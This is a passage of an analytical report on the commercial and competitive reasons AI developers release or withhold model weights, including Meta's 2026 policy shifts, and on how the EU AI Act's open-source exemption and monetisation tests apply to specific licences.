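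DeepSeek raised its own prices sharply on August 16, 2026. It announced separate peak and off-peak rates on the day it launched the finished version of V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). The table shows its prices per million output tokens, based on Rai's figures.

| Model | Old price | New peak price | New off-peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $1.32 | $0.66 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $3.96 | $1.98 |

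Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $50 at the time, so V4-Pro went from about one fifty-seventh of its price to one-thirteenth.

DeepSeek may have charged low prices to win users, then raised them to start profiting from those users. Rai notes that Liang now has to consider investors' expectations for the first time. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", and the lower off-peak price does encourage customers to use its machines when they are less busy. Both explanations could be true. DeepSeek raised its prices but kept its models open, even though V4's MIT licence lets any host undercut it. This supports Liang's claim that openness and profit can coexist, at least while computing power is scarce.

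### Moonshot's shortage of computing power

A developer that can't serve all its potential customers loses less by letting other companies serve them. Moonshot was in this position in July 2026, when it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3. Moonshot wrote that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its estimates and were close to the limit of what its machines could handle, in a notice reproduced in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026). It reserved its existing capacity for current subscribers and promised to admit new ones as it added capacity. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

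Moonshot still published the weights on July 27, as planned. Suppose a developer can serve 100,000 subscribers and 150,000 people want to subscribe. If 40,000 of them go to other hosts after a release, 110,000 are left, and the developer still sells all 100,000 subscriptions.

Even then, releasing the weights costs the developer some revenue. With closed weights, it could raise its price until only 100,000 people still wanted to subscribe, but it can't raise the price as far once other hosts offer the same model. In K3's case this loss was probably small at first, because most of the early hosts charged the same as Moonshot.

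Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that releasing weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have already paid for. A royalty gives Moonshot a share of sales it could not have made itself.

Moonshot cannot take back the release once it has enough machines, so the hosts it welcomed in July will then be competing with it for customers. But a model earns most while it is new, and a shortage of a few months may last for much of that time. Moonshot described the shortage as unforeseen, so it probably made the release less costly without being the original reason for it.

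US export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Chan thinks this makes open weights more attractive to them but doesn't fully explain their choice. The restrictions also complicate the argument that developers release more because they are behind. A lack of chips slows training, which keeps a developer behind the leaders. It also limits how many customers the developer can serve, so the developer loses less revenue by releasing its weights. Developers that are behind may therefore release more partly because they are short of chips, and might start to keep their models closed if they could get enough.

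K3 was close to the leading models. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5. Moonshot still released the weights, though under a stricter licence than it had used for K2. This suggests that how far a developer trails the leaders is not the only factor in whether it releases a model, since a gap this small would have been a good reason to keep K3 closed.

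## How well revenue sources predict releases

Moonshot sells access to its models and had nearly caught up with the leaders when it released K3, so two plausible explanations failed in the same case. One release is a poor test, though. It is fairer to write down what each explanation predicts and then count how many developers fit. The explanations based on revenue and on distance from the leaders give four predictions:

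1. A developer that makes most of its money selling access to models keeps its flagship closed, because it has the most to lose from other hosts.
2. A developer that makes most of its money from complements releases its flagship, because wider use of AI increases its other sales.
3. A developer behind the leaders releases its flagship, while the leaders keep theirs closed.
4. A developer that used to release its flagship stops doing so once it catches up.

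All four predictions concern flagship models, since even OpenAI and Google release the weights of some smaller ones. A company's competitive position can change with a single launch, but what it sells rarely changes from one year to the next. If a developer changes its release policy while selling the same things, that is evidence against the predictions based on revenue.

### Twelve developers in December 2026

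In the table, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leaders and everyone else is behind, except Meta, whose position is disputed. Advertising counts as a complement to AI models because cheap AI may lead people to spend longer with Google's and Meta's products, which earns those companies more. This link is looser than the one between models and chips. A flagship model counts as open if anyone can download its weights, even if the licence requires companies that host it to pay.

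| Developer | Main source of revenue | Revenue predicts | Position predicts | Flagship | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model access | Closed | Closed | Claude Fable 5.2, closed | Both |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and model access | Closed | Closed | GPT-6.2 Astra, closed | Both |
| Google | Advertising, then cloud | Open | Closed | Gemini 4, closed | Position |
| Meta | Advertising | Open | Closed if it has caught up, otherwise open | Muse Wonder, closed | Position, if it has caught up |
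| Amazon | Retail and cloud | Open | Open | Ergo, open | Both |
| Nvidia | Chips | Open | Open | Nemotron 3 Ultra, open | Both |
| Mistral | Model access and business contracts | Closed | Open | Mistral Large 4, open | Position |
| xAI | Subscriptions and model access | Closed | Open | Grok, closed | Revenue |
| DeepSeek | Model access | Closed | Open | DeepSeek V4-Pro, open | Position |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud | Open | Open | Qwen 3.8-Max, open | Both |
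| Moonshot | Model access | Closed | Open | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open | Position |
| Z.ai | Model access | Closed | Open | GLM-5.3, open | Position |

Revenue source correctly predicts six of the twelve outcomes, no better than tossing a coin. Guessing that every flagship is open would get seven right. Three of the seven companies that sell access keep their flagships closed, as do two of the other five, so the rates are nearly the same.

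Position does much better. It predicts ten outcomes correctly and one wrongly, with Meta undecided.

The classifications of xAI and Amazon are uncertain. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which earns most of its money from satellites and rocket launches, so the table classifies xAI by the revenue from its own models. If xAI doesn't count as an access seller, the first prediction is right for only two of six companies. Amazon has also sold closed models under the name Nova. If one of those is stronger than Ergo, Amazon's flagship is closed and both predictions about Amazon are wrong.

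### Access sellers that release and a cloud owner that doesn't

Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all sell access to models whose weights they give away. They lose little by releasing the weights because they are behind the leading developers, but this doesn't explain what they gain.

Some developers that release open weights still try to earn money when other companies sell access to their models. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) explains the revenue limits in recent licences as a way to get those companies to sign revenue-sharing agreements. This makes the prediction's error on Moonshot look smaller.

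If "open" meant that any company could host the model without asking permission, only DeepSeek's and Nvidia's flagships would qualify. The prediction about access sellers would then be right for six companies out of seven, but Amazon, Alibaba and Meta, which mainly sell other things, also restrict hosting of their large open models. Ten of the twelve flagships would count as closed, so guessing "closed" every time would do better than any of the predictions.

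Z.ai's accounts provide a better test of whether the source of revenue affects releases, because within a year the company went from mainly installing models on customers' own machines to mainly selling access. It still published the weights of its flagship, GLM-5.3, though it added a security review for the largest hosts. This is evidence against the idea that selling access makes developers close their models, but one year may be too short for a company to reconsider its policy, especially one whose customers expect open weights.

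The prediction about complements fails most clearly for Google. It sells cloud computing, designs its own chips and earns most of its revenue from advertising, yet it does not release Gemini's weights.

The prediction fails for Google because it is based only on the gains from release. A company that sells complements also gives up E, the profit from exclusive access, when it releases a model, and Gemini is good enough for E to be large. A strong closed model can also attract customers to the cloud that sells it. Amazon and Nvidia had much weaker models and gave up less by releasing them. All three companies sell complements, so the strength of their models is the more obvious difference between them.

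A company with advertising revenue can also afford either to give a model's weights away or to keep the model closed and sell access at a loss. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article on the launch of Muse Spark 1.1, notes that Meta and Google can subsidise their models from advertising, unlike labs that depend on subscriptions and API margins.

Three of the five companies in the table that don't mainly sell model access have changed their release policy since September 2025, though none has changed what it mainly sells. Alibaba was keeping Qwen3-Max closed and Amazon was keeping its Nova models closed, but both have since opened their flagships. Meta's flagship was an open Llama model, and its current flagship is closed.

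### Meta's changes of policy

Meta's changes in release policy are the best documented. Advertising brought in nearly all of its revenue throughout, so comparing its decisions over time avoids many of the differences between companies.

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 and kept publishing the weights of its main models for the next two years. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" and would stop power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). Llama also gave Meta influence among developers, while its rivals earned more by selling access to their models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*. Meta's revenue source and its competitive position could each explain these releases, since it sold advertising and was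 behind OpenAI.

Llama 4 then went badly, and critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the benchmarks used to judge it. *Life After Llama* recounts that Meta reorganised its AI research and, in June 2025, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Fortune reported that by July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

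In April and May 2026, Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's new division. People could use it free in Meta's apps, and selected partners could try it through an API. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Neither Meta's revenue source nor its competitive position predicted its decision to keep Muse Spark's weights closed. Meta still relied on advertising for its revenue. If developers close their models once they catch up with the leaders, Meta should have waited, because Muse Spark came fourth on an index of ten benchmarks, with 52 points against 57 for the two leaders, and was weaker still at coding.

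A better commercial explanation is that Meta had started planning to sell access to its models. *Life After Llama* interprets the API preview as an attempt to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Those sales could matter to the decision even if they were a tiny part of Meta's revenue. Suppose a company has $200 billion of advertising revenue and could make $2 billion of profit a year from a closed model. If releasing the model would wipe out that profit, release makes commercial sense only if it brings in at least $2 billion a year elsewhere, however large the advertising business is. The table's main-revenue column doesn't capture this, because E depends on how much the model could earn, not on its share of the company's sales.

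Meta also gave a reason unconnected with revenue when Wang said in May that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release. Concern about misuse could explain why Meta kept the model closed while it was still behind its competitors, even if its business had not changed. But Meta might have said the same if it had decided to charge for the model.

Meta turned back towards open release on August 10, 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the larger Muse Spark. Zuckerberg published an essay alongside it. Glimmer is much smaller than rivals' leading models and can run on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Open core easily explains the release, because few people who needed Muse Spark would have settled for Glimmer.

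Open core doesn't explain why Meta also said that day that it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Nolan describes the model as Meta's most advanced on the market at the time, so for a few weeks Meta was promising to open its flagship.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues for open releases on the grounds that superintelligence should be in everyone's hands, with "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He contrasts Meta with labs that build AI mainly for companies and governments. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, he also says Meta would resume open releases now that its new AI division was up and running. The implication that the reorganisation caused the earlier closure seems doubtful, because the same division had launched Muse Spark in April, and publishing a finished model's weights takes far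 less work than training it.

Nolan suggests other motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and open release could help it regain momentum, stand out from rivals and make a case for government support. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg did ask for such support in his essay. He wanted Washington to remove obstacles to American open models and to leave distillation alone, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". A developer that is behind has more to gain from learning from other companies' models. Meta's position therefore fits well with both its August promise to release models and the policies Zuckerberg asked for.

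On September 2, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and said it had not decided whether to publish the weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wang called the new model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model. This is the first point at which catching up with rivals could explain the timing, because Meta became less willing to commit to releasing its newest model just as it claimed to have reached them. However, the claim came from Meta, and Constantin notes that such comparisons are hard to check.

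Meta launched Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026, and kept it closed. Meta offers the model through a paid API and a coding product, Muse Code, and reserves the stronger Muse Wonder Full for Muse Code subscribers (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports Wang's claim that the new model matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work. It was Meta's third claim that year to have reached the frontier or come close.

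Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks it is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would mean Meta kept its August promise. That model would have been Meta's flagship in August, but by the October release Meta had launched two stronger ones.

Wang also said Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models" because of "both safety and capabilities", as quoted in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026). "Capabilities" could mean that a stronger model can do more harm, or that Meta wants to keep an advantage over competitors. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) uses "performance" instead, which doesn't clarify which he meant.

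Constantin contrasts the policy with a podcast five weeks earlier, in which Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can release a model to customers while keeping its weights private, as Meta did with Muse Wonder. The policy is harder to reconcile with the August essay, because people who can use the strongest model only through Meta depend on Meta for it.

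Catching up can explain what Meta did in October only if Muse Wonder is close to the leading models. Lambert put the two Wonder models behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and level with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, however, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the standard Muse Wonder 44 points on its index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. If Meta is still that far behind, its position was a reason to expect another open flagship.

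Open core explains the October release better and doesn't require Meta to have caught up. Meta kept the model it could charge most for and gave away Muse Spark Open, whose sales were already threatened by free Chinese models. Lambert ranks it behind two of them, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Meta's gains from the release were still unusually large for a model of that rank. Lambert calls it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" and finds that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. A model well behind the best free models can still be the best available to customers who won't use Chinese ones. Wang said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that those models should be American. According to Kitson, Wang expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open too.

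Safety concerns could also explain why Meta released an open version of Muse Spark in October but not in May. Meta gave the open version additional training against misuse, which could have removed whatever made the model unsuitable in May. By October, people could also download stronger models from Moonshot and Z.ai, which reduced both the harm that Meta's release could add and the sales that Meta could lose. The release therefore fits both safety and commercial explanations, as do Habibi's data on earlier models.

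Meta's decisions show that a company with advertising revenue does not always release its flagship. A change in what Meta expected to earn from its models can explain the closures in April and October, and is consistent with the release of Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. It explains the August promise less well, unless Meta already expected to have something better to sell by the time it published the weights. Outsiders can't see what Meta expected to earn or to have available to sell.

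### How much twelve companies can show

If the five closed flagships were assigned at random among the twelve companies, the chance that all three leaders had one would be 10 in 220, or about 4.5%. That is fairly good evidence that position matters, but the figure depends on who counts as a leader. Lambert's article groups Google with xAI in a second tier behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting only those two as leaders raises the chance to 15%, while adding Meta to the original three lowers it to 1%.

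The table also depends on five other yes-or-no judgements that could go either way: whether Google is a leader, whether Meta has caught up, whether xAI is an access seller, whether Ergo is Amazon's flagship, and whether a restricted licence counts as open. Together they allow 32 versions of the table, and someone who had already settled on an explanation could probably find a version that supported it.

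Whether Moonshot counts as behind the leaders affects two of the predictions. The table counts it as behind, so its open flagship supports the prediction about distance. If K3 came close enough to the leaders for Moonshot to count as level, Moonshot instead contradicts the prediction that developers close their models once they catch up. The same classification has to apply to both predictions. If Moonshot is behind, Meta is the only company in the table that might test the fourth prediction.

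The companies aren't independent data points either. The four Chinese developers share a government that favours open source, limited access to advanced chips and customers who can choose from many free models. All four are behind and release their flagships. A rule that Chinese developers release and everyone else doesn't would be right for nine of the twelve companies, nearly as many as a rule based on position. Outside China, only three of the five companies that aren't among the table's leaders release their flagships. No Chinese developer has yet taken a clear lead, so these data can't separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being behind.

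The table can show that a company's main revenue source is a poor guide to its release policy, but it doesn't prove that revenue has no effect, because five companies are too few to measure a modest one. Habibi found a difference of 18 percentage points between large technology companies and others. Among five companies, that is about one company, so a single unusual decision could easily hide it.

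Choosing different companies would also change the score. MiniMax earns most of its revenue from API access and business services but has released the weights of its M3 model, so including it would add another failure for the prediction about access sellers. Flagships change every few months, so a table made a week before Ergo's release would have listed Amazon's flagship as closed.

The main risk is explaining decisions after they happen. Meta earned most of its revenue from advertising and was behind its competitors, and both facts suggested that it would release the weights of Muse Spark. In April, it kept them closed. Either explanation can still be made to fit by supposing that Meta planned to sell access or expected to catch up soon. But an explanation that fits either decision gives no reason to have expected the one Meta made.

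Habibi's paper comes closest to a prediction made in advance because it predates most of the releases in the table. Its finding about distance has held up well, but Habibi's expectation about small companies has not.

Future releases could help show which explanation is right if people commit to predictions now. If Amazon's next model matches Anthropic's best, the complements argument implies that Amazon will release the weights, while its position at the frontier implies that it won't. If DeepSeek or Moonshot took a clear lead and still published its flagship under a permissive licence, distance from the frontier would be a much weaker explanation. If Meta fell well behind again and didn't release its best model's weights, its policy since October would look less like a response to its position and more like a lasting decision to sell access or limit misuse.

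## What counts as monetisation under the EU AI Act

How a developer makes money from an open-weight model also affects its legal duties under the AI Act. The Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to document them. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from part of this work, provided they don't monetise the model. A developer can usually keep the exemption while selling chips, cloud computing or a stronger model alongside the free one, but loses it if it charges some users for the free model itself.

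### Which duties the exemption removes

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Models with about a billion parameters typically reach that level, so frontier developers' flagship models are far above it. The rules apply wherever the developer is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

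Developers of such models have up to five duties, and the exemption removes three of them, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ.

| Duty | Article | Exempt if the model is open source? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on how the model was built and tested, and give it to the authorities on request | 53(1)(a) | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems | 53(1)(b) | Yes |
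| Appoint a representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | 54 | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | No |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | 53(1)(d) | No |

The exemption in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) requires a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. At a minimum, this information must cover the model's inputs and outputs, what it can and can't do, and what people need to build it into a product.

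The reasons for the exemption are in the Act's recitals, which introduce and explain the law but aren't binding. Recital 102 gives two: open models contribute to research and economic growth, and publishing the weights and accompanying information already makes a model highly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory.

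Neither article mentions monetisation. That condition comes from recital 103, which denies the exemption to anything "provided against a price or otherwise monetised". A developer that lost the exemption only because of monetisation could argue in court that the Commission was enforcing a condition that isn't in the binding text. The word "free" in the articles doesn't clearly rule out monetisation, because in software it traditionally refers to what users are free to do, and even the GPL lets people charge for copies.

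### The legal status of the Commission's guidelines

Most of the detail on what counts as monetisation comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

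Fines are unlikely to be the Commission's first response. Its AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those aren't enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the exemption. The list of amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has no entries between Article 50 and Article 56, so the articles on general-purpose models' duties and on systemic risk remain as they were.

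### Systemic-risk models get no exemption

Developers of systemic-risk models, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, have all five duties even if they release the weights under a fully open licence. They must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and misuse.

The Act automatically classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, even if its training took less computing.

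A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It can argue at the same time that the model isn't among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark results. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the category, and the developer must carry out the extra duties while it waits for a decision.

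A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter and each token of training text:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation includes only those. A 30-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, so models like Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer may well be below the threshold. If Moonshot trained the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, the model would reach the threshold by using 2% of its parameters for each token.

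Distillation makes it easier to stay below the threshold. Under the guidelines, Meta can count Muse Glimmer's training operations without including those used to train Muse Spark, the model it distilled to make Glimmer. It must still count the operations used to generate any unpublished training text for Glimmer.

The exemption therefore matters mostly for smaller models. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, identified no open-source systemic-risk model in August 2025. Developers have since released much larger models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro under the MIT licence. If V4-Pro is a systemic-risk model, its permissive licence doesn't exempt DeepSeek from any of the duties.

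The threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that the Commission planned to review it that year. A higher threshold would make the exemption relevant to more flagship models.

### The licence test

A licence has to grant four rights, and the model doesn't qualify if any of them is missing. The European Commission defines them as follows:

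- **Access:** anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The developer can take reasonable security measures, such as verifying users, if these don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.
- **Use:** the developer won't charge for use of the model or restrict it through intellectual property rights. It can require users to credit it and to pass the model on under the same or similar terms.
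- **Modification:** anyone can alter the model without paying or facing other restrictions.
- **Distribution:** anyone can pass on the model or an altered version, subject to limited conditions such as keeping the copyright notice.

The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence: a restriction to research or non-commercial use, a ban on distributing the model, a requirement to get an additional licence above a certain number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The user threshold matches the terms of Meta's Llama licences almost exactly, and the Hugging Face guide lists Llama 3-8B as not exempt. According to the guide, Apache 2.0, MIT and OpenMDW should qualify.

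The rule that people must be able to use the model for any purpose has one exception. A developer can restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restriction has to be specific, proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria, and it can't unfairly target particular groups of users. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, lists this allowance among the changes between the draft and final guidelines.

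The Commission also describes open-source licensing as a form of licensing "that makes use of copyright", but it is unclear whether copyright covers weights at all, and the guidelines don't address this. The gap probably makes little practical difference, since a developer that claims no copyright restricts users even less.

### The monetisation test

A developer whose licence grants all four rights can still lose the exemption because of how it supplies the model. The table follows the European Commission's examples.

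| Monetisation | Not monetisation |
|---|---|
| Dual licensing that makes academic use free but charges for commercial use or for use above a certain scale | Optional paid services that don't affect free use of the model |
| Support, training or maintenance that users must buy to get the model | Optional paid support |
| Paid services without which the model wouldn't work or be accessible | Paid tools, extensions and update systems that users can do without |
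| Hosting the model only on the developer's own platform, if users must pay or see paid advertisements | Premium versions with advanced features, as long as the free model stays open |

The Commission also counts it as monetisation if people have to hand over personal data to get or use the model, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. A developer that requires an email address before a download and then sends advertisements to it would be monetising the model, but one that only checks the address to block known attackers could fall under the exception. DeepSeek can collect data from people who use its app without this counting as monetisation of its open models, because anyone can download the weights and run them without the app.

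Transactions between microenterprises (businesses with fewer than 10 staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets) don't count as monetisation, but frontier developers are too large to qualify for this exception.

The Commission's distinction between optional and compulsory services is more generous than recital 103, which lists "the provision of technical support or other services" as a form of monetisation without specifying that the services must be compulsory. Read literally, the recital would mean that DeepSeek monetises V4 by selling access to it and Google monetises Gemma 4 by offering it on its cloud. The recital also states that posting a model in an open repository isn't monetisation in itself, but that doesn't help a developer that also sells related services. The Commission's reading is more sensible, since almost every company that releases a model sells something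 connected to it. But a court could reject the guidance that companies selling optional services rely on.

### Hard cases

The next table applies both tests to releases by the developers covered so far and to one hypothetical release. The table leaves out the systemic-risk exclusion, which would override every pass.

| Release | Licence test | Monetisation test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, with optional paid hosting | Pass | Pass |
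| An older model free under Apache 2.0, the newest one sold | Pass for the older model | Pass for the older model |
| Nvidia's models under OpenMDW, which help it sell chips | Probably pass | Pass |
| Kimi K3 | Fail | Probably fail |
| Amazon's Ergo and Mistral Large 4 | Fail | Probably fail |
| GLM-5.3 | Probably fail | Probably pass |
| A model under a GPL-style licence, with a paid exemption from sharing changes | Pass | Arguable |

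An Apache 2.0 model with an optional paid service, such as Google's Gemma 4, is the easiest case. The licence grants all four rights, and customers who don't want to pay Google for hosting can run the model themselves or use another host. Gemma 4 would count as monetised only if running the weights required something that only Google sold, such as a paid program.

The rules are less clear when a developer sells access before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with K3 and Mistral with Large 4. If a developer did the same but then released the weights under Apache 2.0, the model would be on the EU market from the first day of paid access, when it would be available only from the developer for a fee. The developer would therefore need its documentation and EU representative ready at launch. The exemption applies to models that "are released" under an open licence, so it presumably begins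 when the weights are published, but the guidelines don't cover a change of status.

The exemption applies to each model separately. Selling a new model doesn't count as monetising an older one, so a developer that gives away last year's model and sells this year's has to document only the new one.

The Commission treats everything that a developer makes from one large pre-training run, the initial and longest stage of training, as a single model. If a developer releases version 1.2 as open source and sells version 1.3 from the same run, they are legally the same model. The guidelines allow paid premium versions, so version 1.2 should keep its exemption. But version 1.3 isn't open source and needs full documentation, much of which would describe the training that the two versions share, so the exemption for version 1.2 would save the developer very little.

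An old flagship may also still count as a systemic-risk model. The Commission expects the standard for the "most advanced" models to rise over time, but it judges a developer's objections by the standard at the time of notification. The guidelines describe a later reassessment only for models that the Commission designated itself. A model that entered the category by passing 10²⁵ operations may therefore have no clear way to leave it, even if free models became more capable long ago.

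Under Kimi K3's licence, hosting businesses in groups with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Commission's example of a scale threshold counts users rather than revenue, but this difference is unlikely to help Moonshot. The Commission offers its list only as examples, and the list also includes separate commercial licences for particular uses, which would cover a separate licence for hosting. The right to use a model must also extend to everyone, so it makes no difference that most companies never reach the threshold.

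Moonshot has a slightly stronger case on the monetisation test than on the licence test. K3's licence requires an agreement but doesn't mention a price, and the guidelines refer to payment for "use over a certain scale", whereas K3's threshold depends on the size of the whole corporate group. However, Moonshot's reported revenue-sharing agreements make it hard to argue that large hosts can use the model for free. K3 fails the licence test anyway, which is enough to rule out the open-source exemption.

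Its predecessor, Kimi K2, is a closer case. The K2 licence required only that very large products display the model's name. The condition depends on scale, but it requires credit rather than another licence, and the Commission allows developers to require credit. K2 probably passes, unless a prominent label in the product itself goes beyond ordinary attribution.

Z.ai requires a security review of GLM-5.3 hosts above its $10 billion threshold. The review involves no stated payment, so the model probably passes the monetisation test, as long as Z.ai doesn't use the review to obtain a fee. Whether it passes the licence test depends on whether the review is a proportionate safety measure.

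Z.ai can reasonably argue that the review its licence requires is a justified safety measure. A cloud company with millions of customers could give many people access to GLM-5.3's improved ability to exploit software flaws. The threshold for review is an objective number, the licence obliges Z.ai to act reasonably, and the review affects only a few companies that can easily afford it.

The argument against is stronger. The Commission's allowance covers restrictions on dangerous applications, whereas Z.ai restricts a type of company, regardless of what that company's customers do with the model. A host with $9 billion in revenue needs no review, although its security may be worse than Microsoft's. An attacker can also download the weights and avoid hosts entirely. The review therefore does little to reduce the danger it is meant to address, and it singles out the companies that would compete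 hardest with Z.ai's own service.

The Commission might accept a clause that restricts a dangerous use and applies regardless of size. For example, Z.ai could forbid everyone to use GLM-5.3 to break into computers without the owner's permission, or require every host to block such requests. The licences for MiniMax M3 and Muse Spark Open ban military use, which is at least a particular field, though a total ban may be broader than the risk justifies. Both licences also have a $20 million threshold, so they would fail even if the Commission accepted the bans.

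A developer could follow MySQL AB's form of dual licensing by releasing a model under a GPL-style licence and selling exceptions to the duty to share changes. The licence itself would qualify as open source, since the Commission allows developers to require that people distribute altered versions on the same terms. It is less clear whether selling exceptions would count as monetisation. The Commission's example of monetised dual licensing involves a charge for commercial use, which would be free here, but the example also covers any "comparable approach", which could include charging for the right to distribute the model on other terms. This is the only kind of dual licensing that might keep the Act's open-source exemption, but it would bring in little money from hosts.

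### Is the distinction arbitrary?

Open core and selling complements both pass because nobody has to buy the paid product to use the free model. The kind of dual licensing that AI developers now use fails because it makes some users of the free model pay. The test depends on what the developer demands of users, not on how much it earns. Nvidia's models pass even though Nvidia is among the world's most profitable companies. Ergo fails because of its hosting clause, and Amazon could fix that by switching to Apache 2.0 without giving up any of its cloud business.

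In the earlier invented examples, the dominant chip seller that made $960 million from a free model would keep the exemption, while the developer that made $42 million from royalties would lose it. That looks arbitrary, and it favours companies that already have something else to sell. *Open Source and AI*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, finds that the Act's wording interprets "open source" narrowly on commercial terms. The interpretation is looser than the Open Source Initiative's in another respect, since a developer can qualify without publishing its training code.

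The distinction is practical because anyone can check what users have to pay by reading the licence and trying to download the model. A rule based on indirect gains would be nearly impossible to enforce, since nobody can say with much confidence how many chips Nvidia sold because of its free models. It would also exclude almost every company, since even a developer with nothing else to sell gains a reputation from a release. The distinction also fits one of the reasons for the exemption, which is to promote innovation. A hosting clause limits who can offer the model and build a business on it, so the model contributes less to innovation than it would under Apache 2.0.

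The defence is weaker on transparency, the other reason for the exemption. K3's weights are as public as they would be under an MIT licence, and a royalty doesn't hide anything about how the model works. If published weights make documentation unnecessary for an MIT-licensed model, they should make it unnecessary for K3 too. But a developer that can negotiate revenue shares with Microsoft can afford to write technical documentation, and its paying customers have a fair claim to receive it. That justifies the duty to inform companies that build on the model better than it justifies the other duties, because the authorities' need for documentation doesn't depend on who pays.

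## How legal exemptions change the release decision

The EU exemption saves a developer some paperwork, but only if the developer releases the model on qualifying terms. Adding that saving, p, to the earlier comparison means that release makes commercial sense when

**G − C + p > E**

A small p can change the decision only if the two sides were already nearly equal. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) works out how large p has to be and how that depends on the AI model's strength.

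### Players and payoffs

In the theory, a developer owns a general-purpose model with capability α₀. A second company, the specialist, adapts the model for a particular field such as law and raises its capability to α₁. The two companies share the adapted model's revenue, which equals α₁.

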